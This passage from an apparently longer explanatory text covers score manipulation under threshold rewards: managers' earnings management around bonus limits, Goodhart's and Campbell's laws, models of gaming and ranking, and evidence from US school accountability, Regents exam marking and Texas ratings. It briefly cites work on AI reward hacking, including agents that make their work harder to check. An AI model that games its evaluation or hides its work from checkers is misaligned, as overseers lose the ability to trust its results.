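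She may do the same when the threshold is within reach. Suppose earnings before adjustment are 92 this year and she expects 105 next year. Reporting 102 now and 95 next year earns her a bonus on 2, while reporting 82 now and 115 next year earns her a bonus on 15. How readily she gives up this year's bonus depends on what she expects next year, how patient she is and how much she dislikes risk.

Healy tested the theory on 94 of the 250 largest US industrial companies, using the actual terms of their bonus plans. The data covered 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. The theory predicts lower accruals when earnings are below the threshold or above the cap than when they are in between.

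Among plans without a cap, accruals averaged −3.7% of assets in the 74 company-years below the threshold and −1.6% in the 1,006 above it, but negative accruals were about equally common in the two groups (62% and 64%). The results were clearer for plans with a cap, where negative accruals were significantly more common below the threshold and above the cap than in between. Changes in inventory also fitted the theory. Across all plans, they raised reported earnings in 59% of company-years below the threshold, 80% in between and 69% above the cap. Changes in accounting methods did not follow the predicted pattern, perhaps because a company can't easily reverse them a year later.

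Healy recognised a serious problem with the evidence on the threshold. He put a company in the low group if its reported earnings fell below the threshold, but reported earnings include accruals. Suppose a company has a cash flow of 102, and accounting rules force it to write off 5. It reports 97 and joins the low group with a negative accrual, although its manager has done nothing to lower earnings. The low group would therefore contain many negative accruals even if no manager deliberately lowered earnings. Healy also compared companies with similar cash flows, and 18 of 20 comparisons supported the theory, but these tests concerned the cap and left out companies below the threshold.

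Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, used confidential data on individual executives' bonus plans. Like Healy, they found signs that managers lowered earnings when their bonuses were at the maximum. They found no such evidence below the threshold, and concluded that Healy's result there was probably an artifact of his method. Other studies from the 1990s had mixed results. One found that managers below the threshold raised earnings, while another supported Healy using data on business units within a single conglomerate.

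In *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, Ma and Olson (2026) use tax rates to try to separate manipulation from ordinary business conditions. US companies have to estimate their full-year tax rate when they report third-quarter results. If the final rate is higher than this estimate, after-tax earnings are lower than they would otherwise have been. Ma and Olson calculate what each company would have earned at the estimated rate and treat the change after the third quarter as a sign of manipulation.

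Ma and Olson's sample covers 948 company-years from 2010 to 2017. Among companies that missed the threshold, those further below it raised their tax expense more, as Healy's theory predicts. The effect was small. A shortfall one standard deviation larger went with a tax rate about 2.6 percentage points higher, which reduced the return on assets by about 0.15 points. Ma and Olson found no sign that managers lowered earnings above the cap, though Healy agrees with Holthausen and colleagues that managers did.

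Ma and Olson's method is less exposed to Healy's problem because they measure the shortfall before the late tax change. But a company in trouble may have to write off tax benefits it no longer expects to use, which raises its tax rate even if it isn't trying to save earnings for later. They control for unexpected earnings, but this may not remove the effect entirely. The logic of taking a bath is sound and some managers have evidently followed it, but how common the practice is below bonus thresholds remains uncertain.

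### What a low score can mean

Suppose three agents each score 40 against a threshold of 60. The first worked hard and could do no better. The second could have reached 60 but decided it wasn't worth the effort. The third had no chance of reaching 60 this year and moved 10 points into next year. The evaluator sees the same score for all three. That score accurately measures the current attribute of the first two agents, but it shows what the agent is capable of only in the first case. It understates the third agent's current attribute by 10 points.

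An evaluator can sometimes tell why an agent scored low from what happens next. A larger reward or a lower threshold may get a discouraged agent to work, but it won't raise the score of one who is already doing all she can. An agent who moved points into next year should have an unusually good result then, so a two-year average will measure her performance more accurately than either year alone. None of these signs is conclusive, since an agent can also recover from a bad year through luck. A pupil may even score low because a teacher judged by pass rates has stopped helping pupils far from the pass mark.

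Betts and Costrell distinguish between failures that come from sorting and failures that reflect worse incentives when an evaluator raises a standard. Suppose a school raises its pass mark from 50 to 60. A student who still scores 55 now fails, but she knows as much as she did before. If she gives up and scores 30, she has also learned less because of the higher standard. The failure rate rises equally in both cases, so the school has to look at the failing students' scores to tell which has happened.

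## What does manipulation do to the meaning of the score?

High scores can be as hard to interpret as low ones. Suppose ten agents have attributes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. As in the single-test example, the threshold is 10 and passing adds 6 to an agent's payoff, while each point of manipulation subtracts 1 and each point of improvement subtracts 2. Agents who are indifferent between acting and doing nothing choose to act.

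| | No reward for passing | Reward, manipulation possible | Reward, manipulation impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Mean score | 5.5 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Mean attribute | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Mean attribute of those who pass | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Without a reward, only the agent at 10 passes. Adding a reward leads the agents from 4 to 9 to fake the points they lack, which raises the mean score by 2.1 without changing anyone's attribute. If manipulation were impossible, only the agents at 7, 8 and 9 would act, and they would improve. The mean score would then rise by 0.6, all of it from real improvement. An evaluator who compared the two cases by pass rates or mean scores would prefer the case with manipulation, even though no agent improves in it.

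When agents can manipulate, seven of them score exactly 10 and nobody scores between 4 and 9, because agents who act do just enough to pass. A cluster of scores at the threshold with a gap below it is therefore good evidence that agents are responding to the threshold, but it doesn't show whether they are improving or manipulating. If they could only improve, four would score 10 and nobody would score between 7 and 9, which is the same pattern on a smaller scale. To distinguish improvement from manipulation, the evaluator needs a second measure of the attribute, one that agents had no reason to raise.

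The manipulated scores still contain some information about the attribute. Agents who pass have an average attribute of 7, and those who fail have an average of 2. Across all ten agents, the correlation between score and attribute falls from 1 to about 0.81. But the score can't be used to tell passing agents apart, since the agent at 4 and the agent at 10 have the same score.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

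Charles Goodhart described this kind of breakdown in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the example, an agent with one more point of score had one more point of the attribute before there was a reward. With the reward, an extra point of score goes with only about 0.63 more points of the attribute on average.

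The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. Strathern drew on Keith Hoskin, who had put the law in similar terms a year earlier. One of her examples is the upper second-class degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes between students, just as a score of 10 does not distinguish between the seven agents who pass.

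The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. According to *Campbell's law*, the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples is the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers can manipulate this share by recording a complaint only after they have solved the case. They can also raise it by arranging a lighter sentence for a burglar who confesses to other unsolved burglaries, including some he may not have committed. The score then rises while justice gets worse, just as the teacher's pupils gained 10 points in algebra but lost 14 in geometry.

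*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems, uses the names Goodhart and Campbell for a different distinction. In its Goodhart regime, an agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluator checks, so the evaluator can get better results by checking more. In its Campbell regime, the agent also makes its work harder to check. The paper proves results only for the Goodhart regime and presents its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

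### Four variants of Goodhart's law

People now use the term "Goodhart's law" for several different problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal behind it. It starts with an evaluator who accepts everything that reaches a threshold on the measure.

- *Regressional*: the measure contains noise, so selecting high values also selects for luck. If understanding and luck vary equally among students, someone who scores 10 marks above average typically has 5 marks' worth of extra understanding and 5 of luck.
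- *Extremal*: the relationship holds in the ordinary range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the usual way.
- *Causal*: the evaluator's own action breaks the relationship. A teacher who simply raises the marks in the register doesn't teach anyone anything, and the marks become less useful as a guide to what pupils know.
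- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals breaks the relationship.

Threshold manipulation is the kind of adversarial case that Manheim and Garrabrant call a *cobra effect*, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. The evaluator's reward gives the agent a reason to raise the score, and the agent finds a way to do so that the evaluator overlooked. The mechanism is the same as in the causal variant, but here the agent triggers it. If a teacher alters marks, the case is causal when she is the evaluator and adversarial when someone else is judging her by those marks.

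Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an adversarial case in which every score is genuine. If a university will hire whichever of a department's nominees has the best test score, the department can nominate only friends who test well and so make sure that one of them is hired.

Regressional and extremal failures can occur even if agents don't know they are being measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which goes wrong because height is an imperfect guide to ability, even though the players don't manipulate their height. The regressional variant seems the easiest to deal with, because an evaluator who knows how much luck matters can discount high scores accordingly. Manipulation is harder to discount, because how much agents manipulate depends on the rule used to evaluate them.

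The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. Both objections are fair. Luck affects exam marks whether or not anything depends on them, so its effect isn't a regularity collapsing under pressure, which is what the original law describes. The adversarial label covers both the student who copies answers and the department that nominates its friends, although supervising the exam would stop only the student.

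*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), which studies safety audits of online platforms, gives a more precise test for whether a score can be manipulated. It proves that manipulation is possible whenever two equivalent items get different scores. For example, if two posts mean the same thing but an automated detector rates one as more harmful, a platform can improve its audit result by showing users the lower-rated version, without reducing the amount of harmful content they see. The same reasoning applies to exams. If two students understand the material equally well but get different marks because one has seen the questions, the exam can be manipulated.

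### When the ranking survives

A score can still be useful when something depends on it, although Strathern's wording, taken literally, implies otherwise. In the example, the seven agents who pass are still the best seven. Like the bank with its borrowers, the evaluator can also raise the threshold, and at 16 the only agent who passes is the one who really has 10.

In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) prove a related result for applicants who compete for a limited number of places. Each applicant's score depends on her skill and effort, and a given amount of effort is equally burdensome for everyone. In equilibrium, the rewards go to the same people who would have received them if nobody had made an effort. An applicant with more skill needs less effort to reach any given score, so if a high score is worth the effort to a weaker rival, it is worth it to her too. In their model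 the school values the effort, but the argument would also work for faked points.

Liu and colleagues also find that scores bunch. With their illustrative numbers and places for the top 20%, their formula gives every admitted applicant the same score. The burden of the effort equals the full value of the place for the weakest of them, but only about 41% of that value for the best. The school admits the right people but can't tell from their scores which of them are best.

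Manipulation also does no harm to the ranking if better agents find it easier. Suppose the reward rises steadily with the score, and agents with attributes of 4, 6 and 8 fake 1, 2 and 3 points. Their scores are 5, 8 and 11. An evaluator who knows this pattern can work out each agent's attribute from its score. Economists have known since Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling that this is possible when people with more of the quality the evaluator wants to reward can raise their scores more easily.

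The score no longer reliably ranks agents by the attribute when they also differ in unrelated ways. Suppose an agent whose attribute is 6 refuses to cheat, and another whose attribute is 4 is happy to. For a reward of 6, the honest agent will improve by up to three points and reach 9, while the cheat will fake up to six points and reach 10. The cheat will meet any threshold that the honest agent is willing to meet, so raising the threshold can't solve the problem.

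Unequal circumstances have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues consider two groups with equal skills, one of which gets more out of its effort, for example because its schools have more resources. If the same effort produces a score 20% higher in the better-off group, an applicant from that group with a skill of 10 ranks above one from the other group with a skill of 11. The competition therefore ranks applicants by skill and circumstances combined.

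### When a score mixes attributes with gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much information an evaluator loses when some agents are better at manipulation than others. Each agent has a *natural action* $\eta$, which is the score she would get if nothing depended on it, and a *gaming ability* $\gamma$. The natural action is the attribute the evaluator cares about, and all effort is manipulation. There is no threshold. The agent's reward $y$ rises steadily with her score $x$:

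$$y = \beta x + \beta_0.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rule's sensitivity to the score. An agent who fakes $b$ points pays $b^2/(2m\gamma)$, where $m$ is larger the easier the score is to manipulate. Each faked point gains her $\beta$, so she continues until the next one would cost that much. This happens at $b = m\beta\gamma$, and her score is therefore

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma.$$

The more the reward depends on the score, the more the score reflects gaming ability. Suppose $m$ is 1, and one student has a natural action of 60 and a gaming ability of 5, while another has 50 and 20. If the sensitivity is 1, they score 65 and 70, so the weaker student scores higher. If the sensitivity is 0.5, they score 62.5 and 60, so the better student does.

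An earlier paper, *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), showed that higher stakes make agents' behaviour more informative about their gaming ability and less informative about their natural actions. It also showed that letting more observers see the behaviour can leave the original observers worse informed. If landlords and employers started using credit scores, for instance, borrowers would have more reason to manipulate them, and the scores might become less useful to lenders.

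### Why a flatter rule can be more accurate

The evaluator wants each agent's reward to match her natural action, and its loss is the average squared difference between the two. Let $\hat\eta$ be the best estimate of the natural action that a straight-line formula can produce from the score. The loss then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\eta)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\eta-\eta)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat\eta)^2\big].$$

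The *information loss*, $\mathbb{E}[(\hat\eta-\eta)^2]$, is the error that remains even if the evaluator makes the best use of the scores. The *misallocation loss*, $\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat\eta)^2]$, comes from setting rewards that differ from the best estimate.

In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and $m$ is 1. An evaluator who has only seen scores from before the rule existed will choose a sensitivity of 1, because those scores equalled the natural action. Agents respond by manipulating, and the new data support a sensitivity of only 0.5. If the evaluator changes to 0.5, agents manipulate less and the data support 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the process settles at about 0.68, the *fixed point*, where the rule is the best response to the data it produces.

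The fixed point looks like the right place to stop, since the evaluator is making the best possible use of the scores. Frankel and Kartik prove that a lower sensitivity is more accurate. Their formulas give these losses:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best rule with commitment | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
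| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Ignore manipulation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At the fixed point, the misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero, so making the rule slightly flatter barely increases it. A flatter rule also gives every agent less reason to manipulate, which reduces the information loss by more. The evaluator should therefore flatten the rule until any further flattening would increase the misallocation loss by as much as it reduces the information loss. Frankel and Kartik illustrate the result with round numbers, a fixed point of 0.7 and a best rule of 0.6.

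The evaluator has to commit to this rule, because it will be tempted to abandon it. At a sensitivity of 0.59, agents manipulate so little that the data would justify a sensitivity of 0.74. An evaluator that raised the sensitivity after seeing the scores would gain once, but agents who expected this would manipulate more from the start. Competition makes commitment harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up at the fixed point.

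In this example, commitment reduces the total loss by only about 9%. It can help far more when the agents with the lowest natural actions are the best at gaming the score, for example when sellers of poor products are also the most willing to buy fake reviews. In the most extreme cases, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the score, while the best rule with commitment is almost perfectly accurate.

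The result depends on what the evaluator wants. If skill at preparing for a test also predicts success at university, a college may want to reward it. In the example, a rule steeper than the fixed point is better once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college cares about. A steeper rule can also be better if the evaluator values the effort itself. The result also depends on agents differing in gaming ability. If they all had the same gaming ability, the fixed point would reveal everyone's natural action exactly, so flattening the rule would not make it more accurate.

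Frankel and Kartik's proof covers only rewards that follow a straight line, but similar reasoning can apply to a threshold, where the evaluator can reduce the reward for passing. If the reward in the earlier example, with the honest agent at 6 and the cheat at 4, is cut from 6 to 3, the honest agent will improve as far as 7.5, while the cheat will fake only as far as 7. A threshold of 7.5 will then pass the honest agent and fail the cheat, which no threshold could do when the reward was 6.

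### When a higher threshold selects worse agents

Since 2024, several papers have used probability theory to work out when optimizing an imperfect measure more strongly becomes counterproductive. They model the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and examine how the goal changes as the evaluator raises the threshold. The result depends mainly on how common very large discrepancies are.

These papers describe selection among agents who don't respond to the threshold. Their results also apply to manipulation if the discrepancy represents the most that each agent would be willing to fake, because an agent passes whenever this amount covers her shortfall. In the group of ten, this maximum is six points for everyone.

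*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) first considers goals and discrepancies that both follow a normal distribution, so extreme values of either are very rare. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average goal of those above the threshold keeps rising as the threshold rises. When the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance, this average is about 80% of a very high threshold. The correlation between measure and goal among those above the threshold still falls to zero as the threshold rises, because nearly all are only just above it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the measure had stopped working.

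Matters are worse if a few agents can fake almost any amount. Suppose the understanding of 1,000 students is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Ten otherwise typical students hire an expert who can get any mark. Everyone else's mark equals their understanding.

| Threshold | Honest students who pass | Cheats who pass | Average understanding of those who pass |
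|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 305 | 10 | 61 |
| 65 | 66 | 10 | 67 |
| 75 | 6 | 10 | 61 |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 65 selects better students. Raising it to 75 removes most of the remaining honest students but none of the cheats. At still higher thresholds, the average among those who pass falls back towards 50, and the exam selects no better than a lottery. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term *weak* for cases in which the goal stays below some limit however high the threshold goes.

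If the ten cheats were also the weakest students, a very high threshold would select worse students than a lottery would. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case *strong* if the goal falls to its lowest possible value. In one of their examples, large discrepancies are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low. For one choice of parameters, doubling an already high threshold cuts the average value of the goal among those above it to a quarter. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already shown that the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores when extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal.

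*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect objective can be useful when the AI system pursuing it has sufficiently limited capabilities, but leads to catastrophe when the system is sufficiently capable, unless the objective is specified in an enormous amount of detail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation of general-purpose AI becomes harmful, so developers should limit how far they optimise these systems.

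An examiner is in a better position, because they can usually reverse a mistake about the threshold. The school could raise the threshold in steps and, after each one, give a second, closely supervised test to a sample of the students who passed. In the example, this would show these students' average understanding rising to 67 and then falling, while marks on the main exam kept rising.

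## What happened when schools were judged by thresholds?

Since the 1990s, American cities, states and the federal government have judged schools by how many pupils reach a pass mark. Researchers have followed millions of these pupils, some into their thirties. There are usually two thresholds. A pupil passes if her mark is high enough, and a school gets a good rating, or avoids a sanction, if enough of its pupils pass. In most of this evidence the agents are schools or their teachers, and many of their decisions are about which pupils to help.

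### Who gets extra help when only passes count

Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind by Design*, model a school that gives all its pupils a basic amount of teaching and can give some of them more. Pupil $i$ has ability $\alpha_i$, receives extra teaching $e_i$, and scores $\alpha_i + e_i$ plus or minus some luck. If the pass mark is $\bar t$, her chance of failing is $F(\bar t - \alpha_i - e_i)$. The school chooses the extra teaching that minimises

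$$\Psi\Big[\sum_i F(\bar t - \alpha_i - e_i)\Big] + c\sum_i e_i,$$

where $\Psi$ is the penalty for a given number of failures and $c$ is the cost of a unit of teaching. The penalty depends only on how many pupils fail, not on how far they fall short.

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 marks. A unit of teaching raises a pupil's level by one mark, and each pass is worth 20 units of teaching to the school.

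| Pupil's level without extra help | Chance of passing | Extra teaching | Chance of passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.1% | none | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% | 14.8 | 83% |
| 55 | 16% | 9.8 | 83% |
| 60 | 50% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 70 | 98% | none | 98% |

The school brings every pupil it helps up to about 65. Past that point, another unit of teaching adds less than 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of passing, which is worth less than the unit of teaching. Among the pupils who get help, the weakest get the most. But those below about 48 get none, because bringing them up to 65 would take more teaching than a likely pass is worth. They resemble the agents who started too far below a single threshold and did nothing, except that here the school makes the decision to give up.

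If the pass mark rises to 65, the range of pupils who get help moves from 48–65 to 53–70, so a pupil at 50 loses extra teaching and a pupil at 67 gains it. Neal and Schanzenbach point out that a higher standard need not leave more weak pupils without help, because it also increases the number of failures, and if each additional failure is penalised more heavily than the last, each extra pass is worth more to the school.

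### Two reforms in Chicago

Chicago's schools came under threshold-based evaluation twice. From 1996, the city put elementary schools on probation if too few of their pupils read at the national norm. In 2002, the federal No Child Left Behind Act introduced sanctions for schools if the share of pupils who met the state's proficiency standard stayed below a target.

Illinois already had the test it would use for the federal law, but Chicago's schools had faced few consequences from it before 2002. Neal and Schanzenbach could therefore compare fifth-graders who took it in 2002 with those who took it in 2001. Both groups had also taken a low-stakes test in third grade. Neal and Schanzenbach sorted the pupils into ten groups by their third-grade results, with roughly 2,000 pupils per group each year. They used the 2001 pupils' results to predict fifth-grade scores from third-grade scores, then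 measured how far the 2002 pupils' scores differed from those predictions.

Scores in the two weakest groups did not rise, and mathematics scores in the weakest group fell by about 0.04 standard deviations. Pupils in the third through ninth groups did better than expected in both subjects. The sixth group gained the most, just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and more than 0.13 in mathematics, enough to move an average pupil past about 5% of her peers. Results for the top group were mixed.

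The pattern fits the model fairly well. Without the reform, pupils in the two weakest groups would have had less than a 10% chance of reaching the standard in either subject. In the fifth group, the chance would have been just over 20% in mathematics and just under 35% in reading. As a check, Neal and Schanzenbach compared the fifth-graders of 2004 and 2005, who had all taken both tests under the federal law, and found no sign of the pattern.

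The 1996 reform had similar effects. Compared with fifth-graders in 1996, those in 1998 gained about a month of schooling or slightly more in several of the middle groups, and nothing at the bottom. Sixth-graders also faced a another threshold, because the city sent them to summer school if they scored below a cutoff far lower than the national norm. Even the weakest tenth had almost a 20% chance of clearing the cutoff in each subject. Sixth-graders gained more than fifth-graders at every level, and the third and fourth groups gained over two months. A threshold within reach seems to have helped pupils whom the school's own target left out. These pupils also had a reason to work harder, so the difference isn't only due to teachers. In an earlier analysis with twenty groups, the weakest 5% still showed no clear gain.

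Neal and Schanzenbach had no direct measure of teachers' effort, so schools might simply have chosen textbooks and a pace that suited pupils in the middle, which would produce much the same scores. Case studies make it more believable that teachers deliberately chose which pupils to help. At a school in Texas, teachers used earlier results to sort pupils by their chances of passing and concentrated on those who seemed able to meet the standard. A staff member at a Maryland middle school told the *Washington Post*, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." Researchers call this *educational triage*.

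Schools could still have a reason to triage pupils even though the federal law required every pupil to be proficient by 2014. An eighth-grader who reads at a fifth-grade level will probably not pass this year, and by next year she will be at another school. Her present school does the work of teaching her but gets no credit for her later progress. In the promotion-relegation model, this means the school's discount factor for that progress is close to zero.

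### How the pass mark decides who is left out

If schools concentrate on pupils near the pass mark, an easy test should draw attention towards weaker pupils and a hard test towards stronger ones. Jennings and Sohn, in *Measure for Measure* (2014), propose this as a reason why earlier studies disagreed about whether accountability widens inequality. In the large urban district they studied, more pupils passed reading than mathematics. According to The Society Pages' summary, higher achievers missed out in reading, while low achievers were left behind in mathematics. The same schools therefore reduced inequality in reading and increased it in mathematics.

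North Carolina offers a test of the same idea over time, because it made its mathematics standard harder in 2006 and its reading standard harder in 2008. *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage* (Lauen and Gaddis, 2016) found that low achievers then fell further behind pupils near grade level. The records covered 1.9 million students, according to Sparks (2012), who reported on an early version of the study. The study attributed triage to the combination of strict accountability and rising standards, since neither produced it alone, and found it particularly in struggling schools.

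Ballou and Springer (2009) instead compared the same pupils in years with high and low stakes. They could do this because only some grades counted towards a school's result in the first years of the federal law. Across seven states and more than two million pupils, they found the expected trade-off between pupils whose scores could change the pass rate and those whose scores could not, but the effect on any one pupil was small.

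In the state examined in Education Next's *Accountability Incentives*, however, pupils already above the threshold made larger gains than one would expect under triage, even in failing schools. That counts against the claim that schools neglect everyone who is likely to pass, but it is less of a problem for Neal and Schanzenbach's model, in which a pupil slightly above the line still gets help because a bad day could make her fail. In the example, a pupil at 62 has about a one-in-three chance of failing without that help. The neglect of strong pupils is also less well established than the neglect of weak ones. In Chicago, gains extended to the ninth group out of ten.

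### A second test with nothing at stake

Neal and Schanzenbach deliberately did not address whether the higher scores came from learning or from coaching. Researchers usually check this by giving the same pupils a second test that covers similar material but has no consequences for the school, so teachers have little reason to prepare them for its format.

In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the economist Brian Jacob describes how he studied Chicago's 1996 reform. He had scores going back to 1990, so he could look for a sudden break in the trend when the reform began. He also compared Chicago with other cities in Illinois and the Midwest to rule out the effects of state and federal policy. These comparisons can show that the reform raised scores, but not what the higher scores meant. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues,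 2016) cites Jacob's work among several studies in which high-stakes scores rose, often dramatically, while scores on a low-stakes test of similar content rose only slightly or not at all. It also lists his work among studies that found schools narrowing what they taught.

Other places had results like Chicago's. Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* compared state test results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that states did not use to rate their schools. It found considerable score inflation in several states, including states with quite different tests. Some of the improvement was probably real, because other researchers have found gains on low-stakes tests too, though Deming and colleagues describe these as smaller and inconsistent across grades and subjects.

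Triage may have harmed the passed-over pupils less than high-stakes scores suggest. Jennings and Sohn found no effect on inequality in low-stakes reading and mathematics tests of similar skills. They attribute this to teachers giving pupils near the pass mark more practice in skills specific to the high-stakes test. If so, the passed-over pupils missed mostly coaching. Neal and Schanzenbach's results for Chicago could overstate the harm to the weakest pupils for the same reason.

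The gap between high-stakes and low-stakes test scores is an imprecise measure of manipulation. Pupils may try less hard when nothing depends on the result, which would lower their low-stakes scores even if they had learned a good deal. The tests may also cover slightly different material. If a school has moved lessons from geometry to algebra, for example, the gap depends on how much geometry the low-stakes test contains.

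### Marks that stop exactly at the line

New York's Regents exams provide more direct evidence of manipulation. High-school students have to pass these exams to graduate, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65 out of 100. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked them, including the essays. In mathematics and science, teachers also had to mark an exam a second time if it scored between 60 and 64, just below the 65 cutoff.

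Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. In the example of ten agents, a cluster of scores at the threshold could come from improvement or manipulation. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, attributes the cluster here to manipulation. Only the markers had the charts for converting points into final scores, so a student could hardly aim for exactly 65. Manipulation also fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-marking near misses, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

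Dee and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff in the core subjects. The raised scores made up about 6% of all exams taken. The share of near misses that teachers raised ranged from 24% at the tenth percentile of schools to almost 60% at the ninetieth.

Incentives such as school ratings, performance pay and graduation rules could not explain the manipulation as a whole or the differences between schools. The amount of manipulation did depend on which teachers in a school marked the exam. Dee and colleagues conclude that an important motive was to spare students the consequences of failing. The teachers acted as if the student's reward were partly their own, so removing the school's reward for a high pass rate would probably not have stopped them.

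Dee and colleagues estimated the effect on students by comparing how outcomes changed after the reforms for students with scores in the range that teachers used to inflate and for other students. An inflated score raised the chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. An extra mark could help a student on the verge of dropping out to graduate. But a student who would otherwise have had to repeat the introductory material might have learned it well enough to continue. The leg-up effect is always a benefit in the promotion-relegation model, but the New York results suggest that it can be negative when the next level depends on what the agent skipped.

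Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Dee and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which inflated marks led students to get an extra half year to a year of education. When Romania installed cameras to stop cheating in its school-leaving exam, fewer poor students went to college. But American students from middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school.

Looking for pile-ups of scores at the threshold detects only manipulation that stops once a pupil reaches it, such as a teacher finding one more mark in an essay. If a teacher coaches the whole class in exam tricks, scores rise across the range and the distribution stays smooth. A pile-up also requires someone who can control the score closely. In Neal and Schanzenbach's model, luck affects every score, so a school can concentrate all its efforts on pupils near the threshold without producing a pile-up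 there.

### Two thresholds in Texas

Students' long-run outcomes are much harder to manipulate than their test scores. A school can raise a mark or excuse a weak student from the exam, but neither will get her a degree or a wage. These outcomes also capture benefits that no test measures. But they take a decade or more to collect, and they combine the effects of everything a school did in response to the threshold.

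Deming and colleagues followed 887,713 Texas students who started high school between 1995 and 1999. The state rated each school Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, based mainly on pass rates in tenth-grade reading, writing and mathematics exams. It calculated separate pass rates for white, black, Hispanic and poor students, if the group made up at least a tenth of the school, and the lowest rate determined the rating. In over 90% of cases, the lowest rate was in mathematics.

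To avoid the lowest rating, Low-Performing, a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, and the requirement rose by five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. The threshold for the Recognized rating rose from 70% to 80%. Newspapers published the ratings, and a Low-Performing school could lose its leadership or close.

Pass rates on the tenth-grade mathematics exam rose from 57% to 78% in six years, which became known as the "Texas miracle". But the exam had also become easier, and Deming and colleagues had no earlier students to compare, so they used the rising thresholds for school ratings. They predicted each school's pass rate from its students' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores. A school with a predicted rate of 35% was safe in 1995, had an even chance of an Acceptable rating in 1997, when the threshold was 35%, and had very little chance a year later. Deming and colleagues compared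 students in the years when their school was at risk with similar students at the same school in years when its rating was not in doubt. They assigned each student to the first high school she attended, so a school could not improve its results by getting her to leave.

Pressure to avoid the lowest rating made students, on average, 0.8 percentage points more likely to pass mathematics on time, 0.6 points more likely to attend a four-year college and about 0.4 points more likely to get a degree. The average increase in earnings at age 25, $141 a year, was too small to distinguish from chance. Pressure to reach the Recognized rating had no clear average effect on mathematics scores, college or earnings.

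These averages hide large differences between students. The table gives the effects on those who had failed an eighth-grade exam. All are statistically significant except the −0.4.

| Outcome for students with low eighth-grade scores | Pressure to avoid Low-Performing | Pressure to reach Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 points | −0.4 points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
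| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly in special education by tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Mathematics credits in high school | +0.07 | −0.11 |

About 10% of students with low eighth-grade scores attended a four-year college and 5% earned a degree, so changes of one or two percentage points are substantial. Their average earnings at 25 were about $14,000. Neither kind of pressure clearly changed college attendance or earnings for students who had passed their eighth-grade exams. When their school was at risk of the lowest rating, these students were 0.7 percentage points less likely to pass mathematics on time, which is a small sign of the trade-off between students that triage would produce.

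### Why the responses were opposite

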